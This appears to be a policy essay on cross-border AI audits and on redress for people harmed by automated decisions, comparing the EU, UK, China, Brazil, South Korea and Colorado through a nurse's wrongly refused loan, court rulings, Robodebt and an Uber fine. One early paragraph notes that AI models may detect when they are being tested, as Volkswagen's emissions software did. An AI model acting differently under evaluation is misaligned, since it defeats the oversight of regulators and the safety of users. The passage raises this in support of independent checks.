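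A common method exists for some automated tests of general-purpose AI, but not yet for tests of agents or of whether AI can help with weapons. The vehicle rules suggest that regulators can share evidence before they agree on a pass mark, provided an authority is competent to judge a safety case. No approvals under Regulation No. 185 exist yet, so it is not yet clear whether other countries will trust that authority's judgement in practice.

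A more serious obstacle is that a product may detect when it is being tested, as vehicle regulators have already found. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. European authorities had approved the cars, and mutual recognition made the mistaken approvals valid across the EU. American regulators, who were outside that system, exposed the deception after researchers measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. AI models may detect tests without any instruction from their developers, so governments that share audits should keep the right to run their own checks and should monitor models after release.

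Joint supervision of auditors looks more achievable. No group of governments jointly recognises and monitors AI auditors, as the MDSAP regulators do for medical device auditors, but governments could start without agreeing on a safety threshold. They would need common rules on auditors' skills, independence and access to models, and one country's regulator could observe an audit on behalf of the rest. Illinois will need auditors for frontier developers by January 2028. If other governments helped write the criteria for choosing these auditors, they would have more reason to trust the audit reports.

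An agreement on AI audits could also easily leave the final decision to each government, but most governments have no such decision to make. A medical regulator can use an audit report because it must decide whether to license a device. Few authorities outside the EU have comparable powers over AI developers. In a country without them, an excellent foreign audit would inform officials but would not lead to any particular action.

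The lack of legal decisions also weakens the commercial reason to join. MDSAP saves a company money because one audit replaces several. Frontier developers face very few compulsory audits so far, so a shared one would mostly be an extra cost. Canada's experience suggests that one market companies want to enter could change this by requiring an audit and accepting only auditors that several governments had recognised. Public purchasing could have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If each government creates its own audit first, companies will have a stronger reason to want a common one, but officials will have separate systems to defend.

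Experience in other fields supports most of these conditions. Faveri and colleagues examined nanotechnology, European geographic data, telecommunications and the internet, and drew four lessons: governance frameworks should be adaptable, definitions and measurement standards should be set early, trust should be built through verification, and technical and regulatory specialists should work together. The second supports the need for a common method. The EU defined a nanomaterial largely by the share of its particles between 1 and 100 nanometres across, but laboratories' instruments did not all count such particles the same way. A research project, NanoDefine, then had to work out which methods could apply the definition. An AI law that refers to a "dangerous capability" before anyone can measure it would create the same problem.

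The geographic data case shows why participants need to benefit. In 2007 the EU's INSPIRE directive required public bodies to publish maps and environmental data in common formats. Many missed the deadlines, although the duty was binding. They had to pay to convert their data, while the benefits went mostly to others.

AI models need auditors even though internet protocols spread across the world without an official inspector. A computer that does not follow the protocols fails to connect, and its owner notices at once, whereas a company that buys an AI model with a faulty safety audit may notice nothing until the model causes harm.

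## Redress: explanation, human review and compensation for a person harmed

Even a well-audited system makes some wrong decisions, and an audit report does little to help the people those decisions affect. New York's bias audits, for instance, show how a tool treats groups but don't explain why it rejected a particular applicant.

Imagine a nurse applies to a lender in her own country for a loan of €5,000. The lender buys credit scores from a company abroad and automatically rejects anyone who scores below 600 out of 1,000. The scoring company has confused the nurse with a person of the same name who has an unpaid debt, so she scores 540 instead of 680. She receives the rejection within seconds, with no reason given. Her options for challenging it depend on where she lives.

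### The same refusal in six places

| | Must she be told that software decided? | Reasons | Human review | Where to complain | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | On request | Yes | Data protection authority | Court claim, if she proves damage |
| UK | Yes | Yes | Yes | Data protection regulator or financial ombudsman | Court or ombudsman |
| China | General duty of transparency | On request, if the effect is significant | She can reject a fully automated decision | Departments in charge of personal data | Court claim; the company must prove it was not at fault |
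| Brazil | General duty of transparency | On request, except for trade secrets | A review, but not necessarily by a person | Data protection authority | Court claim; the judge can shift the burden of proof |
| South Korea | The company must publish its criteria | On request | Limited for loan applications | Data protection authority | Court claim; the company must prove it was not at fault |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Yes, before the decision | Within 30 days of the refusal | Yes | Attorney general | None under this law |

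**In the EU**, Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the lender relies on the contract or consent exception, the nurse can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

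The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive requires a lender that rejects an application to disclose any automated assessment and offer a human one. National rules under the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision about them, unless other EU law already provides that right. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, but the duties for listed systems start only in December 2027, so the article will probably be of little use before then.

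**The UK** replaced its old Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026, as *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes. Companies may now make significant decisions automatically without fitting one of the EU's three exceptions, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get human intervention. The nurse loses very little from this change, because her lender could probably have relied on the contract exception anyway. She can also take the lender to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and can order a firm to pay compensation.

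Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, contains a similar pair of rights. A person significantly affected by an automated decision can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by automated means alone. The same article prohibits unreasonable differences in price between customers.

Article 20 of Brazil's 2018 data protection law explicitly covers credit profiles. It originally provided for review by a natural person, but the government removed those words before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore them in 2019, and the president vetoed the change. A Brazilian lender can therefore review the nurse's application by running it through the software again, which would produce another 540 if nobody had corrected the data. If a company cites trade secrets to avoid explaining its criteria, the data protection authority may audit the system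 for discrimination. Brazil's pending AI bill, in the version the Senate passed in December 2024, would add a right to human review for high-risk systems.

Since March 2024, people in **South Korea** have been able to refuse fully automated decisions or ask for an explanation. The right to refuse does not apply if the decision rests on consent, a law or a contract, and a loan application probably counts as a step towards a contract. The nurse can still ask for an explanation, and a separate law on credit information lets her demand a new calculation if the underlying data are wrong, which is more useful to her than the right to refuse.

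**Colorado** replaced its 2024 AI Act before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions on matters such as credit, jobs, housing and insurance (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*). It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. Lawmakers dropped the duty to carry out impact assessments but kept the requirements for notice, records and human review (Goodwin, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*). If the lender refuses the nurse's application, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in plain language, and to tell her how to correct her data and request a human review (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*). The law includes special accommodations for creditors, so her lender's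 duties may be lighter than those described here.

The nurse cannot sue under the Colorado law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 a company has 60 days to correct a violation that was neither knowing nor repeated. The attorney general's office has also said that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objects that such a statement is not binding and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The statement is also discouraging for the nurse, because a single case of mistaken identity is neither egregious nor intentional. Her better route is federal law, since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons and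 lets them sue a lender that withholds them.

Colorado's law has one clear advantage over the others, which is that its test requires only that the software's output had more than a trivial influence on the decision. In the other five places, the main rights depend on software having made the decision alone, so a lender might escape them by having an employee approve each rejection. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's but set a very different threshold. A company that serves both states will therefore have to decide separately under each state's rules whether a tool is covered.

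The EU may also change its rules. The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider reform of data law, but a Council draft from early 2026 appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. EU governments agreed their joint position on 21 October 2026, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The current Article 22 remains in force until the two agree on a text.

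### When a credit score counts as a decision

The nurse's lender could blame the company that calculated the score, and that company could answer that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU closed most of this gap in responsibility in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to say which factors it had used and how it weighted them. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

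Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. As for its effect, the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Because the bank drew strongly on the score, the judges treated the score itself as a decision.

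The judges were also worried that splitting the work between two companies would leave OQ unable to get the explanation she had a right to. If only the bank had made a decision, she could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling did not outlaw credit scoring. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the case went back to the German court, which had to establish whether the score had determined this refusal, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA met the exception's conditions. The judges also did not say what percentage of low-scoring applicants a bank must reject before it counts as drawing strongly on the score. A bank that rejects 97 percent of them clearly does, but one that rejects 60 percent could argue either way.

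The nurse's lender applies a fixed cut-off, so the scoring company would fall under Article 22 even though it never dealt with her. The same reasoning could cover a company that sells CV rankings to employers who interview only the top ten. The ruling does not bind British courts, because it came after the UK had left the EU, but they may take it into account.

### What an explanation has to contain

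In the second case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. Yet the information the agency later gave CK suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not properly explained its assessment, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and the Austrian judges asked the EU's court what a proper explanation would include.

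In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an expert appointed in Vienna had proposed disclosing the data used, the mathematical formula, the value that CK, the person scored, received for each factor, the intervals within which different data received the same value, and other scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check the result. The Court of Justice of the EU instead held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step satisfies that right, because most people could not understand either. The company must provide an explanation even if its system is complex.

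The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how much different data would have changed the result. The nurse would see the mistake at once if her explanation read, "You scored 540. An unpaid debt of €3,200 lowered your score by 140 points, and without it we would have approved the loan."

But a company could also give her a true explanation that hides the error. It might tell her that she would have passed if she earned €400 more a month. With complex models, many changes can reverse a result, and the company chooses which one to mention. The ruling offers some protection because the explanation must also let her understand which of her personal data the company used. Her separate right to a copy of the data should also reveal the debt.

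The court held that a company does not have to disclose its trade secrets to every customer, but cannot use them as a reason to explain nothing. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The court also held that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The ruling binds other national courts that face the same issue, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a compliant explanation.

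This procedure could also work outside Europe, since Brazil already lets its authority examine information withheld as secret, though only to check for discrimination. It is slow, however. CK won in 2019, but in 2025 she was still disputing what the decision entitled her to, and few people would pursue a case about a €10 phone contract for more than five years.

### Does human review correct errors?

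A right to human review assumes that the reviewer will notice the software's errors. The evidence for this is mixed, and results depend heavily on what the reviewer knows.

In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group fell from 82 to 46 percent. A loan officer usually has far less training and direct evidence to rely on than these radiologists, who were specialists looking at the images themselves.

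Human review can be worse in everyday practice. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different kinds of help. Staff could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. This suggests that the review was mostly a formality, though it does not prove that the unchanged results were wrong. Poland abolished the system in 2019.

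However, a study of a child abuse hotline in Pennsylvania found that staff were less likely to follow a risk tool when its score was wrong (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020). A technical fault had caused the tool to show some incorrect scores, and the staff did not know about it. But they had spoken to the caller and could read the family's records, so they had independent grounds for doubt.

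The nurse needs a reviewer like the hotline staff. An employee who sees only "540, reject" will confirm the refusal, but one who can see the debt, ask her about it and compare dates of birth would probably find the mistake within minutes. Review is much more useful if the reviewer receives the underlying data, has time to examine it, and can change the result without a manager's permission. None of the six legal texts fully specifies these conditions.

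Regulators and courts have begun to reject human reviews that are only nominal. European guidelines quoted by Rijo require that human involvement be "not a token review". In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam considered Uber's human checks on some drivers' deactivations little more than symbolic. EU data protection authorities will examine automated recruitment together in 2027, and Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* predicts that they will look at cases where a recruiter can reject a candidate with one click but rarely has reason to disagree with the algorithm. An authority could test fairly easily whether a review is nominal by asking how often reviewers change a result and how long they spend on each case.

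### Robodebt

All these rights depend on a person suspecting a mistake and asking about it. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, hundreds of thousands of people received the same wrong decision, and most of them did not know why.

From 2015, the Australian government used an automated process to find people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. The process compared the income recipients had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the figures did not match and the person did not supply other evidence, the process divided the yearly income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

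That calculation was often wrong for people with irregular work. A man might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lose his job, and correctly claim benefits for the second half. Averaging would give him an income of A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when he earned nothing, and the government would demand money back. To prove otherwise, people in his position had to find old payslips, sometimes from more than five years earlier. The method was simple arithmetic, not AI, but a more sophisticated system could produce the same kind of error and would be harder to understand.

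Some people did obtain redress. From 2017, members of an administrative tribunal set aside individual debts because averaging did not prove that the person owed money. The government did not appeal these decisions and the tribunal did not publish them, so each ruling helped one person while the department kept sending the same demands to others. The government did not concede that such a debt was unlawful until November 2019, in a court case brought by Deanna Amato.

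In 2021 the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It agreed to refund that money, cancel the remaining debts and pay another A$112 million in a class action settlement. An equal share of the settlement for everyone who had paid would be about A$294 before legal costs. After a royal commission revealed in 2023 how much officials knew, the government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million, or about A$1,100 for each of the 433,000 people.

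The refunds worked better than the individual appeals because the government used its own records to find the people it owed, and most did not have to apply. Mass redress needs somebody who recognises that many complaints have the same cause, a complete record of whom the system affected, and the power to correct every case at once. The organisation that made the mistake must have the duty to search for the people affected, because a person who has received a plausible but wrong explanation may never complain.

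Provisions for collective legal action are uneven across the six jurisdictions. In the EU, approved consumer organisations can sue on behalf of a group, including over breaches of the GDPR. In China, prosecutors and certain consumer organisations can sue when a company violates the data rights of many people. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new law.

### Fines and compensation

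A regulator's fine punishes a company but does not compensate the people the company harmed. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching the GDPR's rules on automated decision-making (Article 22) and its duty to inform people (Article 13) (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). It was the second-largest penalty under EU privacy law, according to Gore-Langton (2026), *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*.

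Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and covered 2018 to 2022. Uber plans to appeal, so a driver who lost his income in 2019 has waited seven years for a finding that may not be final. He would still have to bring his own claim to recover any money, though the finding would make that claim much easier to win.

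Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a person can claim compensation for financial loss or distress. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a breach alone is not enough, but that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. The company avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible.

The nurse's claim is probably too small to justify a lawsuit. If she borrows the €5,000 elsewhere for a year at 18 percent instead of 8 percent, she pays €500 more in interest, which is probably less than a lawyer would cost. A corrected decision within a week would be worth more to her than a successful lawsuit two years later. Compensation matters far more for somebody who lost a home or a job.

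The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made larger claims easier. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the claimant proved that the company was at fault, the court could in some cases have presumed that the fault caused the system's harmful output. The directive would have covered discrimination and other breaches of fundamental rights as well as physical harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

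The loss of the directive affects the nurse less than some other claimants, because the GDPR already requires the company to prove that it was not responsible. The loss will most affect claimants who can rely on neither data protection law nor product liability.

### Product liability for software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law, covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers download it or use it online. The only software it exempts is free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The maker is liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care.

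Consider a man with diabetes whose phone app recommends ten times too much insulin, so that he ends up in hospital. His claim would proceed roughly as follows:

1. He presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the app's recommendation and his medical records.
2. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, for instance its test results and error logs. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
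3. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the app was defective. It does the same if the app broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
4. If he still faces excessive difficulty because the technology is so complex, he has to show only that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.
5. The maker can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

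In most AI cases, the main obstacle is that the company holds the evidence and the claimant could not interpret it anyway. The second and fourth steps address this. The maker also remains responsible for defects from later updates it controls.

But the directive does not help the nurse. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. Under its preamble, financial loss alone, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability. These are the harms that scoring, hiring and benefits software usually causes. The EU has made it easier for people physically injured by AI to get compensation, but it has withdrawn the proposal that would have helped many of the others.

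### When the supplier is abroad

The nurse's lender is local, but the scoring company is foreign, which makes almost every step harder. She first has to find a court with jurisdiction over the company. The GDPR lets her sue in the country where she lives, and it applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. China's law also applies abroad in similar situations and requires foreign companies to appoint a representative in China.

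Even if she wins, she may not be paid. If the scoring company has no assets in Europe, she would need a court in its home country to enforce the judgment. European regulators have similarly struggled to collect tens of millions of euros in fines from Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. She may also be unable to sue the company's local GDPR representative in its place, because the English High Court ruled in 2021 that a claimant could not do so.

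Evidence can be just as hard to obtain. A court that wants documents from abroad usually has to ask the authorities there, and many countries that have joined the Hague convention on evidence restrict pretrial requests for documents. Chinese law prohibits companies from giving foreign courts personal data stored in China unless the Chinese authorities approve. A Brazilian judge examining a score calculated in Shanghai might never see the records.

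The third problem is deciding which firm in the chain has to pay. A court in a discrimination case might find $10,000 in damage and consider the lender 30 percent at fault and the foreign scoring company 70 percent. Colorado's new law divides liability in such cases between developers and deployers according to fault, so the claimant could recover $3,000 from the lender and would have to pursue the other $7,000 abroad. Under the GDPR, each company that shares responsibility for the damage is liable for all of it, so the claimant could claim the full $10,000 from the lender, which would then have to recover the scoring company's share.

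The European approach is much better for the claimant because it leaves the cross-border dispute to the two companies. It is harsher on small lenders, which may have little bargaining power over a large supplier. Colorado has addressed part of that problem. According to Holland & Knight (2026), its law voids contract terms that make one party cover the liability another incurs through its own discriminatory acts, so a powerful supplier could not use its contract to shift that cost to the lender.

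The Product Liability Directive also tries to ensure that somebody in the EU is answerable. If the maker is outside the EU, an injured person can claim from the importer or the maker's authorised representative, and sometimes from the warehouse company that shipped the product. This should work for a robot vacuum cleaner, but less well for an app bought directly from a foreign website, because it may have no importer.

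Cooperation between regulators can replace some of these lawsuits. The French drivers could complain to the French authority, and the Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. This works because the two authorities enforce the same law and have a duty to cooperate. No comparable arrangement covers the data protection authorities of all six places.

### What a modest minimum would leave out

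The six sets of rules are similar enough to suggest a modest minimum. People would receive notice that software had played a significant part in a decision, the main reasons for the result, a human contact who could change it, and somewhere to complain. Colorado's new law already contains most of this, but no general right to compensation. The EU and the UK provide the full minimum for fully automated decisions. China, Brazil and South Korea would each have to strengthen at least one part; Brazil, for example, would have to strengthen its rule on who carries out the review.

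One objection is that this leaves people without a remedy. An explanation does not repay lost wages, and a company could provide all four elements and still refuse to change anything. Reviews on request may also correct few errors. Suppose a lender rejects 10,000 people, 500 of them by mistake. If 4 percent of those 500 ask for a review, and reviewers catch half of the errors in those 20 cases, 10 people get their loans. The other 490 remain wrongly rejected, even though the lender has respected everyone's rights.

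The objection is not very convincing in the nurse's case. She wants the loan, and the reasons together with a competent reviewer would probably get it for her without a foreign court or a theory of damages. Her own country's regulator can also act against the lender, so the arrangement works even if the scoring company ignores her. The objection is right for somebody like the Australian who repaid a debt he never owed, because he needed his money back and needed the government to notice that his case was one of several hundred thousand.

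Two additions would answer much of the objection without requiring countries to harmonise their compensation laws. The complaints body should be able to order a company to correct a decision, not only to explain it. A company that confirms an error should also have to check whether the same fault affected other people, and tell anyone it did. In the nurse's case, the scoring company could search for other debts it had matched by name alone, which would take far less effort than waiting for each victim to complain.

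Companies would object to the cost, and a duty to search could discourage them from admitting errors. The regulator would therefore need the power to order a search when it saw several similar complaints. Claims for serious losses would still have to go to court, where the claimant's chances would depend on the country, the type of harm and where the supplier keeps its records.
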